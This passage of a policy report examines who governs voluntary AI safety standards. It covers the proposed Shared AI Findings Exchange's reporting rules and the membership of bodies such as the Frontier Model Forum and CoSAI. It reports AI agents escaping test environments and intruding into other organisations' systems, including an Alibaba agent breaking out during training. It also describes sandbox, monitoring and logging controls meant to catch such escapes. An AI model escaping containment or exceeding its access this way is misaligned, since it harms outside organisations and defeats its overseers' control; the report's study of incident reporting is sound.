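# Who governs voluntary AI safety standards: membership, sovereignty and enforcement

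## What is a voluntary AI safety standard, and who makes one?

A voluntary AI safety standard is a written rule or method for building, testing or running artificial intelligence (AI) systems safely that no law requires anyone to follow. It might cover how to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, how long to keep records of what an AI system did, or what to tell customers about known faults. Some companies write these standards alone, and others write them in a consortium, a body in which separate organisations, often competitors, work together under agreed rules. In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with its rivals Anthropic and Google on an industry standards body, according to eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026), an AFP news agency story.

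Outside AI, the word "standard" has a fairly settled meaning. The International Trade Centre's *International standards* defines it as a document that a recognised body approves by consensus and that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. The US Office of Management and Budget, which sets policy for federal agencies, is more specific in *Circular No. A-119*, which includes test methods, definitions of terms and management practices but excludes institutional codes of ethics. On that reading, a company's list of AI principles is not a standard, but its written procedure for testing a model could be one.

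The office also reserves the term "voluntary consensus standard" for standards from bodies that open their process to interested parties, prevent any single interest from dominating, handle objections and appeals fairly, and decide by general agreement, though not necessarily unanimously. Rules that three large AI companies settled among themselves would be voluntary but would not qualify.

### How a voluntary rule comes to bind

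Suppose a group of software companies publishes a one-line standard: keep a full log of every action an AI agent takes, for one year. (An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal through a series of actions, with little human supervision.) Nobody has to obey the standard when it is published.

Then a hospital buys an AI agent to pay its invoices and writes the standard into the contract. If the supplier deletes the logs after a month, the hospital can sue. A city government adds the same requirement to its purchasing rules, so companies that keep no logs can no longer bid for its work. An insurer covers losses caused by agents on condition that the customer keeps the logs, and may refuse a claim if the customer hasn't kept them. Finally, a regulator refers to the standard in a regulation, which, as the International Trade Centre explains, can turn a voluntary standard into a technical regulation.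 Each of these steps allows more people to act on a breach without changing the standard's wording.

*Circular No. A-119* requires US federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards instead of government-only standards in their purchasing and regulation, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. An agency that chooses its own standard must report why.

California ties its law to voluntary standards more loosely. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires large developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company approaches "industry-consensus best practices". The law does not require companies to adopt a particular standard, but if a company commits to one in its framework and then ignores it, the state's Attorney General can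 seek a civil penalty.

### From a company's own policy to statute

Rules for AI safety range from promises that a company makes to itself to laws that apply whether it agrees or not.

| Kind of rule | Who writes it | Who checks it | Who can punish a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | The company | The company, or a tester it invites | Nobody directly, though customers and staff can leave |
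| Joint pledge | The signatories, often with a government as host | Each signatory, for itself | Nobody directly, though critics can publicise a breach |
| Consortium standard | The members | The members, or an auditor if they appoint one | The consortium, if its rules allow, or a partner under contract |
| Co-regulation | Industry and others, within aims fixed by law | The company first, then a public authority | The public authority, under the law behind the rules |
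| Statute | A legislature, often leaving details to a regulator | A regulator or other public authority | A regulator or court |

The first three rows are forms of self-regulation. The European Parliament, Council and Commission's *Interinstitutional agreement on better law-making* (2003) defines self-regulation as the adoption of common guidelines by businesses, associations and other groups "amongst themselves and for themselves". That wording fits a pledge or a consortium better than a policy one company writes alone, but people in AI governance commonly use the term for all three. The agreement defines co-regulation as a legislature setting objectives and entrusting recognised parties in the field with attaining them. The last row, binding regulation, covers rules that public authorities make and enforce whether or not anyone has signed up to them.

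Twelve companies had published their own frontier safety policies by December 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Companies have also made joint pledges, including the White House commitments in 2023 and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024. China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance organised a counterpart, a safety commitment signed by Chinese companies, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026).

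Pledges are weak because the companies that make them also check compliance. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which compares several systems of AI governance, calls every component of the White House and Seoul pledges self-referential because the companies define safety, judge whether they have met their own definition, and interpret the results. No institution can use the pledges to make a company delay or withdraw a product.

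A consortium could do better than companies that certify themselves, depending on how its members set it up. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, is one such consortium, and the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which appeared in draft in August 2026, would be another. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of which governance methods are feasible once a model is in use, describes enforcement under self-regulation as relying on reputation, contracts and pressure between companies. It rates some methods as blocked in that setting because they need a trusted outside verifier. But its definition of self-regulation excludes consortia that set up accredited laboratories or independent auditors, and it acknowledges that such arrangements could raise the ratings. The finding therefore applies to companies that certify themselves, and a consortium can choose to use outside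 verifiers instead.

Europe's main example of co-regulation is the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), the EU's AI Act imposes duties on the companies that supply the most powerful models, and the code explains how to meet them. Signing is voluntary. A company that follows the code is presumed to meet the corresponding duties, while a company that stays out must show compliance in some other way. Twenty-four companies had signed when the article appeared, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta refused but remains subject to the Act, and the European Commission's AI Office can investigate and fine companies whether or not they have signed.

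Gardhouse and colleagues nonetheless discuss the code under the heading of self-regulation. More than a thousand people and organisations helped draft it, and independent experts chaired the process, but the Act gave model companies the leading role. The finished text also lets each company choose the safeguards it considers "appropriate" and justify the choice. Public backing adds less to the code because each company decides most of what it has to do.

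The same document can also move down the table. Safety frameworks began as company policies. When it passed *SB 53*, the California Legislature noted that major developers had already made publishing these frameworks an industry best practice, but found that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The law made publication mandatory for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

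### One agent, from training to use

The hospital's invoice agent shows whom a standard would have to reach. Its history starts with a cloud provider, a company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google that rents out the computers on which models are trained and run. Nearly all AI deployments depend on cloud companies for computing and storage, according to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of AI supply chains. A cloud provider can see how much computing a customer buys and can cut the customer off, but it usually knows much less about what the customer's model does.

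The developer trains the model on those machines and decides what goes into the training, what tests to run and when to release. It has never heard of the hospital. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that developers know their models' limitations and known ways of failing, but not how people will use them.

A software company then builds the agent around the model. It writes the instructions, sets the permissions and connects outside tools, in this case a payment service and a database of suppliers. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how the agent's coordinating software passes each request to the model, receives text and proposed tool instructions, approves them and sends requests to the tools. The toolmaker can therefore refuse a request through its access controls, but may see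 none of the reasoning behind it. The software company sees how the parts fit together but relies on the developer for knowledge of the model, and is often smaller and less technically capable.

The hospital sets the agent's goal and spending limit, and can switch it off. It understands best what a wrong payment would cost, but may not know about faults that others found further up the chain. A supplier waiting for payment at the end of the chain is an affected third party. It had no part in making or choosing the agent, sees only that a payment has not arrived, and can complain or sue.

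Names for these roles vary. In this account, both the software company and the hospital are deployers, since each puts an AI system to use in its own work or products. Reed and colleagues use "deployer" only for the software company and call the hospital a "user". Under the AI Act, the hospital is the deployer and the software company is a "provider". *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which classifies 1,901 AI incidents, uses the Act's terms and adds "upstream provider" for whoever supplied the part that failed.

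If the agent pays a forged invoice, the model may have misread the document, the software company may have granted too much authority, the database may have returned a false record, or the hospital may have set its limit too high. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why the organisation using an AI system may not have foreseen such a risk. Companies further up the supply chain keep what they know confidential, they sometimes do not know that they have created a risk, and some failures arise from interactions between the parts, so they appear only in use. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the "many-hands problem" and suggest pooling information from the whole chain in the AI Office or another central body. The problem was less severe for older AI systems built for one task because, as *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) observes, their supply chains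 were usually tightly integrated.

Legal writers disagree about who should be responsible for the loss. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* holds the end user ultimately responsible for using the chain at all. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes recording who controls each layer of a system and holding that party liable if the layer fails. The second approach matches responsibility to control more closely, but it works only if investigators can tell which layer failed. With a forged invoice, they may need records from four organisations to do so.

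Three more groups have a stake but are not part of the chain. Independent researchers can test a released model and publish their findings, but they need the developer's permission to examine its training or logs. Governments have the strongest powers. Under the AI Act, authorities can demand documents, data and in some cases source code, and can order a system off the market, though much of what they learn comes from company reports, complaints and whistleblowers. Civil society groups, such as consumer and rights organisations, can speak for people like the unpaid supplier. The European committee that writes standards for the AI Act is formally open to these groups, but Gardhouse and colleagues report that few take part, often because they lack resources or awareness.

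### Why competitors write rules together

Joint rules take companies' time and money and limit their freedom, but rivals have several reasons to accept them. One is reputation, because an accident with one company's agent is likely to make hospitals wary of every company's agents. According to eNCA, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a conference in September 2026 that people get "very scared" at any implication that some in the industry might not do the right thing.

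Companies also face the same attackers. A criminal who learns to fool one invoice agent with a forged document will try the same trick on others. A company that keeps quiet about the attack protects its image for a while, but if they all keep quiet, each learns about the attack only when it becomes a victim.

Competition is a further motive. A company that spends two extra months on testing is at a disadvantage if that lets a rival reach the market first. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* describes how, when one developer weakens its standards, market pressure pushes the others to follow. A common rule could remove that disadvantage, but only if each company can check whether the others are following it. The researcher Jonas Schuett has argued that the high cost of pausing development gives companies strong incentives to comply only superficially, a point that *Frontier Safety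 Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* takes up.

Companies also write voluntary standards to forestall legislation. Few would admit to this, so the evidence is mostly circumstantial. Companies with rules already in place can tell legislators that statutes are unnecessary, or at least offer them a text to copy. California's legislators nearly did copy such rules, which suggests that voluntary rules may shape a law without preventing it. US Senator Bernie Sanders wants "binding international safety rules, not voluntary standards from the industry".

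Some companies suspect that the motive is self-interest. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He wrote that the dispute is over who writes the rules, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules protect. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against an industry standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic went ahead with plans for one, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, without government oversight (The Information, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*). A demanding rule could make agents safer and also be too expensive for a small competitor to meet, so the motives behind it are weak evidence about its merits.

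More depends on three choices that the founders of the body that writes the rules must make. The first is who belongs, which determines whether the hospital and the unpaid supplier have any say alongside the developer. The second is what each member keeps under its own control, including whether the software company has to hand over its logs after the forged invoice. The third is whether the body that learns from such a failure may also punish the company for it. A company that expects a penalty has a reason not to report the failure.

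## What would the Shared AI Findings Exchange ask of its members?

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is a proposed system for reporting security failures that involve AI. Members would report these failures in confidence, warn the organisations affected and keep detailed records of what happened. The exchange would look for faults that recur across the reports and recommend ways to prevent them. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of companies and other organisations, published the proposal on 4 August 2026 as a request for comments, a draft open to criticism and amendment.

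Organisations often investigate AI security incidents internally, and the lessons stay inside the company, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). The foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, is running the consultation.

### How the alliance began

In July 2026 it emerged that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had left their test environments and entered other organisations' systems. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the models acted autonomously and that OpenAI's models hacked several organisations. One was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. Justin Philip Flores, a reader commenting on CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, writes that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on 16 July and that OpenAI disclosed it on 21 July. He says Anthropic did not look at its own logs until OpenAI's disclosure.

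Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July. According to Nvidia's launch announcement, *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety*, members would use open technologies to fix and disclose vulnerabilities. More than thirty organisations took part at the start, including Microsoft, SpaceX and Siemens, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance*. Eight days after the launch, the alliance had more than 120 members, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

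OpenAI, Google and Anthropic stayed out of the Open Secure AI Alliance. All three sell access to models that outsiders cannot inspect or modify, whereas the alliance's website text, *AI security has to be built in the open*, calls open models "foundational to secure AI". OpenAI and Anthropic were still not members in early September, according to The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation*. There is no public sign that any of the three has joined since, and they have been planning their own standards body.

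The absence of OpenAI and Anthropic leaves a large gap, because their models were involved in the incidents that prompted SAFE. If SAFE had existed in July with the same members, neither company would have had to report to it. Hugging Face could have described the intrusion from its side, including when it began and what the intruder accessed, but it could not have explained how the models got out of their test environment, which is what other developers would most need to know.

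Some observers were also uneasy about Nvidia's role. In *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026), the technology journalist Steven Vaughan-Nichols calls it "a little troubling" for one company to direct most of an industry consortium. On 2 September the alliance moved to the Linux Foundation, which had been a partner from the start. Vaughan-Nichols expects the move to make companies more willing to contribute code and research, because they no longer need to worry that Nvidia controls the result.

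Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat led the drafting of SAFE before the move, while the alliance was still Nvidia's project. Cisco and CrowdStrike sell security products, so they know the field well, but they could also profit if SAFE recommended the kind of control they sell. Hugging Face had just been a victim of the kind of incident that the draft covers.

### Who could join

The drafters want members from the whole AI supply chain. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) gives the classes:

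- model developers
- AI deployers
- enterprise customers
- independent security researchers
- operators of critical infrastructure
- government and standards organisations
- providers of evaluation, hosting, cloud services and tools

Almost everyone involved with the hospital's invoice agent would fit one of the classes on this list. The developer and the cloud provider have their own classes, the payment service is a tool provider, and the software company that built the agent is a deployer. The hospital could join as a deployer or an enterprise customer, and perhaps as an operator of critical infrastructure. The supplier waiting for its money has no obvious place, since no class covers affected third parties. Consumer and rights groups have no class either.

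Governments and standards bodies would be "non-controlling observers". The Linux Foundation says the governance is intended to be independent and to represent the different groups, with no single vendor or part of the industry controlling the findings. The rules would apply equally to open and proprietary AI systems.

The foundation also sets out the draft's core principles. Reporting is confidential, and affected organisations are told promptly. Analysts look for lessons rather than someone to blame, and they review the whole system, not just the model. They base their advice on evidence and give it in a form that organisations can put into practice and check. The last principle is independent governance.

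### What members would have to report

Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes three kinds of event that members would agree to report. The first is an AI system accessing or exploiting another organisation's system without authorisation. The second is a breach of confidential information. The third is an AI system that keeps probing a live target after its operator has begun to suspect that it has no permission to do so.

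In that last case, suspicion is enough. Suppose a security company hires out an agent that looks for weaknesses in customers' networks, and an engineer notices that one address on the agent's list may belong to a different company. If she stops the agent while she checks, this rule does not apply. If she lets it run until she is certain, the company has an event to report, even if the agent never gets in. The rule gives operators a reason to stop early, but it has less effect on those who monitor their agents too little to become suspicious.

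The draft states that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable," and that a belief that the environment was simulated does not remove the duty to report. Developers often test agents against imitation companies with imitation data, and an agent that reaches a real network during such a test may carry on as though the network were part of the exercise. The developer can explain that nobody meant to attack anyone, but must still report the incident. This makes the duty easier to apply, because what an agent accessed is a matter of record, whereas people can argue for months over what its operators intended.

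Members would also report certain near misses. If a firewall stops an agent from leaving its test environment, nobody is harmed, but the attempt shows that only the firewall prevented an escape. Near misses are harder to define than break-ins, since an agent under test may run into hundreds of barriers a day and most of those encounters mean little. The reporting threshold would need to be high enough that analysts aren't overwhelmed by trivial reports, but low enough that they learn about a weakness before it hurts someone.

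These categories are narrower than the phrase "AI incident" might suggest. When the hospital's agent pays a forged invoice, it uses a payment service it is allowed to use and discloses no secrets. The hospital loses money, and other hospitals would benefit from knowing about the trick, yet the payment fits none of the three categories. The hospital might still submit it as a near miss or a voluntary report, since SiliconANGLE describes a channel that also accepts "agent misbehavior". Discrimination, bad medical advice and other harms that involve no break-in or leak are even further from what the drafters had in mind.

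### The records behind a report

The draft would require members to preserve evidence after a reportable event. This evidence includes the prompts the agent received, its traces (step-by-step records of a run), its calls to outside tools, and the system's logs and configuration. Members would also record which versions of the model and its safeguards were running and which outside services the system relied on. They would keep the identities, permissions and credentials the agent used, any human approvals, and a full timeline.

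Each kind of record helps with a different question. The configuration may show that somebody left a network connection open. The permissions show whether the agent exceeded its authority or used authority that it should never have had, and the approval records show whether a person approved the action. Investigators also need version numbers because developers update models often, and a test of this month's model may not reproduce what last month's did.

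Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, compared these records to an aircraft's flight recorder. He told Axios that the recorder is the harness, the software around a model that supplies it with information and carries out its actions. He argued that because everything the agent does passes through the harness, security experts with access to its records could work out better controls for the whole industry. But if an agent starts a program on somebody else's computer, the harness may not record what that program does, and investigators would also need the other computer's logs.

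Flores recounts an incident at the Chinese company Alibaba that shows why one set of logs may not be enough. A cloud firewall caught an agent called ROME breaking out during training. The team in charge assumed it was a conventional security incident, and traced the activity to its own agent only after matching the times in the firewall's log against its training records. For many companies, those two sets of records would belong to different organisations, which is a practical reason to include cloud providers in SAFE alongside developers.

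It also shows that members cannot preserve some records when part of the supply chain stays outside. A member that builds agents on an OpenAI or Anthropic model can preserve its own prompts, tool calls and approvals, but not records that only the developer has, such as internal test results or changes to the safeguards.

The AI company TinyFish objects to the list on different grounds. Its paper *What the evidence list actually defines* counts nine categories of evidence and argues that the list also determines which incidents the institution recognizes, because an event that leaves none of the listed records goes unnoticed. The objection has some force for failures that the logs don't capture. If an agent reads out confidential figures in an unrecorded phone call, the most important evidence is a person's memory of the call. A required list is still better than letting each company decide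 after an accident what to keep, and the drafters could address much of the objection by accepting witness accounts.

Keeping the records also creates a risk, because prompts may contain patients' details and stored credentials that still work would be valuable to a thief. A careful member would cancel the credentials the agent used and record which ones they were, without storing usable copies.

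### How a review would work

SAFE's reviewers would look at every part of the system that could have failed: the model, its safeguards, the tools, the runtime environment (the software and machines the agent runs on), the monitoring, the people in charge and the outside suppliers. They would also ask whether a cloud, evaluation, data or tooling partner had undermined a protection the member relied on.

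Suppose an agent leaves its sandbox, an isolated test environment, and reads a supplier's confidential files. Investigators who looked only at the model might conclude that the developer should train it to respect boundaries better. A wider review might find that the cloud provider had changed a default setting the week before, which opened the sandbox to the internet, and that the monitoring software raised an alarm at two in the morning, when nobody was on duty. The member could fix the setting and the staffing within a day, while retraining the model would take far longer and might not work.

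An organisation affected by an incident could correct errors in SAFE's findings but could not veto the findings. Companies need to be able to correct errors because outside reviewers will sometimes misread an unfamiliar system. If companies also had a veto, they would tend to block the findings that embarrassed them most, which are often the ones other members most need.

SAFE would draw up recommendations from repeated failures. Some would be documents, such as guidance on responding to an incident. Others would be in a form computers can use directly: tests any member can run, policies software can enforce, detection rules for security programs, and model configurations to copy.

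The draft already lists possible measures against agents reaching real systems by mistake. One is to block every outgoing network connection unless somebody has approved it. Another is to limit the agent to an allowlist of targets it may contact. The draft also lists independent checks of the isolation, real-time monitoring of the agent's actions, and an automatic stop when the agent's permissions are unclear. In the supplier's case, either of the first two measures could have prevented the breach whatever the model tried to do, as long as the cloud provider's new setting did not override it.

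These measures are familiar in computer security, so SAFE would mostly contribute evidence about which of them fail in practice and how often. The value of that evidence would depend on the number of reports. If ten members described the same faulty setting, the exchange would have a strong case for a recommendation, while a single report might reflect one company's carelessness.

Members would get recommendations, not orders, though any buyer, even one outside SAFE, could make a recommendation binding by contract.

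### One incident, from January to April

The deadlines are the most concrete part of the draft. Suppose the agent in the previous example belongs to a SAFE member and reads the supplier's files on Monday 4 January 2027. If every deadline is counted from that day, the member's calendar looks like this.

| What has to happen | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| The member tells the supplier | As soon as possible | No fixed date |
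| The member tells customers of a credible exposure of data | 72 hours | Thursday 7 January |
| The member sends SAFE a first, confidential report | Four business days | Friday 8 January |
| A wider advisory follows, where warranted | Two weeks | Monday 18 January |
| The member publishes a preliminary factual report | 30 days | Wednesday 3 February |
| The member reports on its remedies | 90 days | Sunday 4 April |

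The member tells the supplier first because the supplier can immediately change its passwords and find out what else the agent touched. The member then tells its customers if the files may have included their data. The word "credible" means that the member cannot wait until it has proved exactly which files the agent read.

By Friday the member has to tell SAFE what it knows, which after four days may be little more than the date, the system involved and the supplier's name. An early report is still useful. If two other members have reported similar escapes that week, SAFE can see a pattern that none of the three could see alone, and a warning to others by 18 January might spare a fourth company. The warning can be useful without naming the member or the supplier.

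The public report due in February is separate from the confidential one, and the duty to publish it is much weaker. The draft, as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, makes publication "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints". Some of those constraints are sensible, because a detailed account would show attackers where to look if the sandbox software still has the flaw, and the police may ask for silence while they investigate. But almost any company facing a possible lawsuit can cite a legal constraint, so a member that wanted to keep quiet after 3 February could easily find a reason. The April deadline is only for an update on the remedies, so a member could meet it with the repairs unfinished.

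A weekend can widen the gap between the two notices, because the 72 hours include weekends and the four business days don't. If the agent had got out on Friday 8 January, the customers' deadline would have been Monday the 11th and SAFE's would have been Thursday the 14th, a gap of three days instead of one.

It also matters a great deal when the deadlines start. Suppose the member notices the January breach only on Monday 1 February. If the deadlines run from the event, it has already missed the first three and has two days left to publish. If they run from discovery, it should tell SAFE by 5 February and the public by 3 March. Starting from discovery is fairer, since members cannot report breaches they do not know about, but it gives them little incentive to look for breaches.

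In the July incident involving OpenAI, Hugging Face detected the intrusion on 16 July, by Flores's account. Counting from that date, a first report to SAFE would have been due on 22 July. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July, a day before that deadline and weeks before the 30-day deadline for a public report. SAFE's timetable would not have required OpenAI to disclose sooner, except to any customers whose data was exposed, who should have been told by 19 July. In Anthropic's case, if Flores is right that the company was not checking its logs, a deadline that runs from discovery would not have started.

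### What the draft leaves open

The drafters do not settle who would pay for SAFE. Having analysts read reports at short notice and storing sensitive evidence securely would both be expensive. If a few large members provided most of the money, the promise that no vendor controls the findings would be harder to believe. Charging every member the same fee would address that concern but might keep out the independent researchers the drafters want to attract.

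The draft names the classes of member but does not specify how many votes each would have, or whether a majority could overrule a class that objected. A definition of "near miss" that suits cloud providers may burden small deployers, so the voting rules could change what members have to report.

The draft also sets out no consequence for a member that fails to report. Members would agree to report, but their compliance would rely on goodwill and the fear of being found out. A customer could add a consequence by writing SAFE's reporting rules into a contract, as the hospital did with its logs. Honest reporting also carries a risk because, as Axios points out, SAFE offers no legal protection for what members disclose. TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity* makes the same complaint.

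There is no start date either. Until the founders choose one, the deadlines apply to nobody.

### The response so far

The Linux Foundation is taking comments on GitHub, a website for working on shared code and documents, where anyone can propose changes to the draft's wording. Julien Soriano, who helps run security at Nvidia, told Axios in August that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. He was speaking for one of the companies that wrote the draft, about a week after it came out and before most potential members had to decide anything.

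The fullest public response comes from Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official and licensed pilot. Writing for CircleID, he supports the idea and thinks industry should keep building it. His main objection is that no international public institution appears in the draft. SAFE's designers modelled it on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, where a public body with no power to punish receives the reports. SAFE's reports would instead go to an exchange built around the participating organisations.

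Accascina would let public-interest institutions help define the incident categories, data formats and tests, and help distribute the lessons, but would not give them a veto or access to confidential reports. He does not want SAFE to become an intergovernmental body. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose members are mostly rich countries, already runs a monitor of AI incidents and has worked on a common reporting format. Accascina also wants organisations from a wider range of countries to take part from the pilot phase onwards. He argues that by the end of a pilot, the categories and working habits will be established and the founding members will hold most of the evidence.

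Accascina is most specific about publication. He says individual reports should stay confidential and the lessons should be public, with exceptions that are narrow, documented, open to review and limited in time. A company should be able to correct mistakes and point out concrete dangers, but it should not be the only judge of whether publication is safe. The rule against vetoes only partly meets this demand, because a company that cannot block a finding may still be able to delay its publication by citing security or the law. Accascina also argues that publication is in members' own interests. Many people outside SAFE build and run AI systems, and if they never hear the lessons they will repeat the same mistakes, some of which will harm members.

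Flores doubts that SAFE would hear about enough incidents. He writes that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft stray whether or not the pilot reports it, while a body that relies on AI companies to volunteer evidence can't see what they don't report. Accascina called this a very good point and replied that SAFE would at least offer a common system of record where none exists.

Victims and cloud providers can sometimes see what a developer has missed or would prefer not to mention. Hugging Face, the victim in one case, noticed OpenAI's models, and a cloud firewall detected Alibaba's agent in another. If SAFE accepts reports from victims and cloud providers about other companies' agents, it will have a partial check on its members' honesty, though it would still miss any intrusion that the victim did not notice.

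In early September, the alliance's website listed SAFE as its current request for comments. By early December 2026, there was no public sign that the alliance had adopted a final text, opened the exchange to reports, or set a date for either.

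## Who gets a seat, and who gets a vote?

SAFE's drafters have not yet decided its voting rules. Five bodies that already work on AI safety and security differ widely in how they admit members.

The Frontier Model Forum has six member companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is a larger group of paying sponsors that writes security guidance under OASIS Open, a non-profit that hosts standards projects. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, runs the NIST AI Consortium. The Appia Foundation, which the Linux Foundation launched in June 2026, is writing criteria for assessing AI systems. Partnership on AI brings companies together with academics and civil society, and in Europe it does this through a steering committee.

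| Body | Entry test | Fee or agreement | Who votes | Who takes part without a vote | What it produces | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Frontier models, a public safety record and a promise to contribute | Fees for at least three years; a voluntary sharing agreement | Member companies, through the board | No observer class listed | Briefs, reports, research grants and a private exchange of findings | Business customers, victims, civil society and most makers of open-weight models |
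| CoSAI | Payment of dues; technical work is open to all | $1,300 to $70,000 a year | One vote per sponsor that signs a contributor licence, plus technical experts | Unpaid contributors | Public security guidance and software tools | Rights and consumer groups, among the top sponsors |
| NIST AI Consortium | Relevant technical ability; first come, first served | A joint research agreement; no fee announced | No members' vote announced; NIST selects the members | Members, in six task groups | Draft standards, test methods and documentation templates | Mistral, xAI and Chinese developers, on the 2024 list |
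| Appia Foundation | Membership in one of three tiers | Tiered membership; no prices listed | A Steering Committee takes some central decisions | A planned advisory board | Assessment criteria, still in draft at the launch | Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and civil society, among the founders |
| Partnership on AI (European committee) | A mix of companies, researchers and civil society | None given in the committee's list | No voting rules in the list | No observers in the list | Shared practices for governing AI | Small community groups |

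### What it takes to get in

The Frontier Model Forum has the strictest entry requirements. According to its *Membership* page, a company must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must also publicly acknowledge that these models pose risks to public safety and society, publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks, and have a review process that can delay or suspend a release. The company must support safety research, including evaluations by outsiders, and must take part in the Forum's work and help fund it for at least three years.

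The capability requirement is easier to meet than it sounds. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page counts a general-purpose model as "frontier" if it outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least twelve months. In December 2026, a company therefore only has to beat models that were already in wide use a year earlier, so it can be many months behind the leaders. The safety requirements probably keep out more companies. To meet one of them, a company whose leaders think the risks are exaggerated would have to say otherwise in public. This gives members less to argue about, but they also hear less from sceptics.

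Representatives of the member companies make up the Forum's board, and the members' fees fund it. The Forum does not lobby.

Each organisation that sponsors CoSAI can have one seat on its governing board and one vote. According to CoSAI's *Join Us* page, general sponsors pay by size, from $2,600 a year with fewer than ten employees to $31,500 with 2,000 or more. Premier sponsors pay $70,000. A ten-person security company that pays $6,300 therefore has as much say as Google or Microsoft. The premier fee also buys publicity and, under OASIS Open's *Membership Agreement* (2025), funds extra services to the project. To get a seat on the board, a sponsor must also sign a contributor licence, which sets the terms on which others may use its work.

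The Agentic AI Foundation, another industry body, charges much more for its top tier. It sells at most eight platinum memberships, for $370,000 each, or $350,000 to organisations that already belong to the Linux Foundation. Its associate members have no vote and no representation on the board. Despite these prices, the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) reported 305 members in October, less than a year after its launch.

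People can do much of CoSAI's work without paying it anything. OASIS Open's *Open Project Rules* (2022) allow anyone to comment on a draft and, after signing a licence, to propose changes to it. The rules also give at least one voting seat on the board to technical experts, who don't have to come from a sponsor. But the board decides who sits on the technical steering committee, which fills that seat, so experts from outside the sponsors mostly need the sponsors' help to get a vote. The committee's co-chairs work for IBM and Anthropic, according to CoSAI.

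NIST chooses the members of its consortium. Organisations with relevant technical abilities send a letter of interest, and the agency accepts complete letters in the order they arrive. Each member then signs a cooperative research and development agreement, a contract for joint research with a federal agency. When NIST called for new members in May 2026, it mentioned neither a fee nor a members' vote.

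That call also changed the consortium's purpose. NIST had launched it in February 2024 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium, with more than 200 members, to support "safe and trustworthy" AI. Under a new administration, the agency dropped "Safety" from the name and directed the work towards measurement, innovation and adoption, including the promotion of American AI. Existing members had to sign an amendment accepting the changes. NIST may well have consulted them, but it made the decision itself. A government host can bring in organisations that no industry body would invite, but a change of government can also change the work they are asked to do.

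Appia's founders come from several points along the supply chain. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced thirteen, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, which supply models and computing, and industrial and financial companies such as Siemens, Ericsson and Mastercard, which use AI in their own businesses. Nemko and Naaia help to assess AI systems, and Armilla AI insures them. Armilla's chief executive, Karthik Ramakrishnan, said he wanted criteria that would let insurers "price AI risk and stand behind it".

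These companies want different things from the same document. A developer would prefer criteria that its models already meet, whereas an insurer loses money if a system passes the assessment and then fails in use. That gives Appia a check that the Forum lacks. The assessors' interests are less helpful, because elaborate criteria bring them more paid work.

Any Appia member can join the groups that write the specifications, but other benefits vary by membership tier. The Appia Foundation's Steering Committee will decide whether the foundation runs its own assessment schemes or only supplies criteria for schemes run by others. The Joint Development Foundation, which hosts Appia, also hosts a project where general members can join the working groups but not the steering committee. If Appia works the same way, a small company could write much of a specification and have no say in who uses it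 to certify products.

Partnership on AI puts critics and companies on the same committee. Its 18-member European Steering Committee includes staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Amazon, researchers from policy institutes such as Chatham House, and a representative of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety. In July 2026, the institute gave OpenAI and Google DeepMind an overall grade of C. The committee's member list gives names and employers but no voting rules. The committee may need few votes for its work, which Jasmien César of Mastercard described in Partnership on AI's announcement as sharing best practices on tools and methods of oversight.

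### What members of a small group can tell each other

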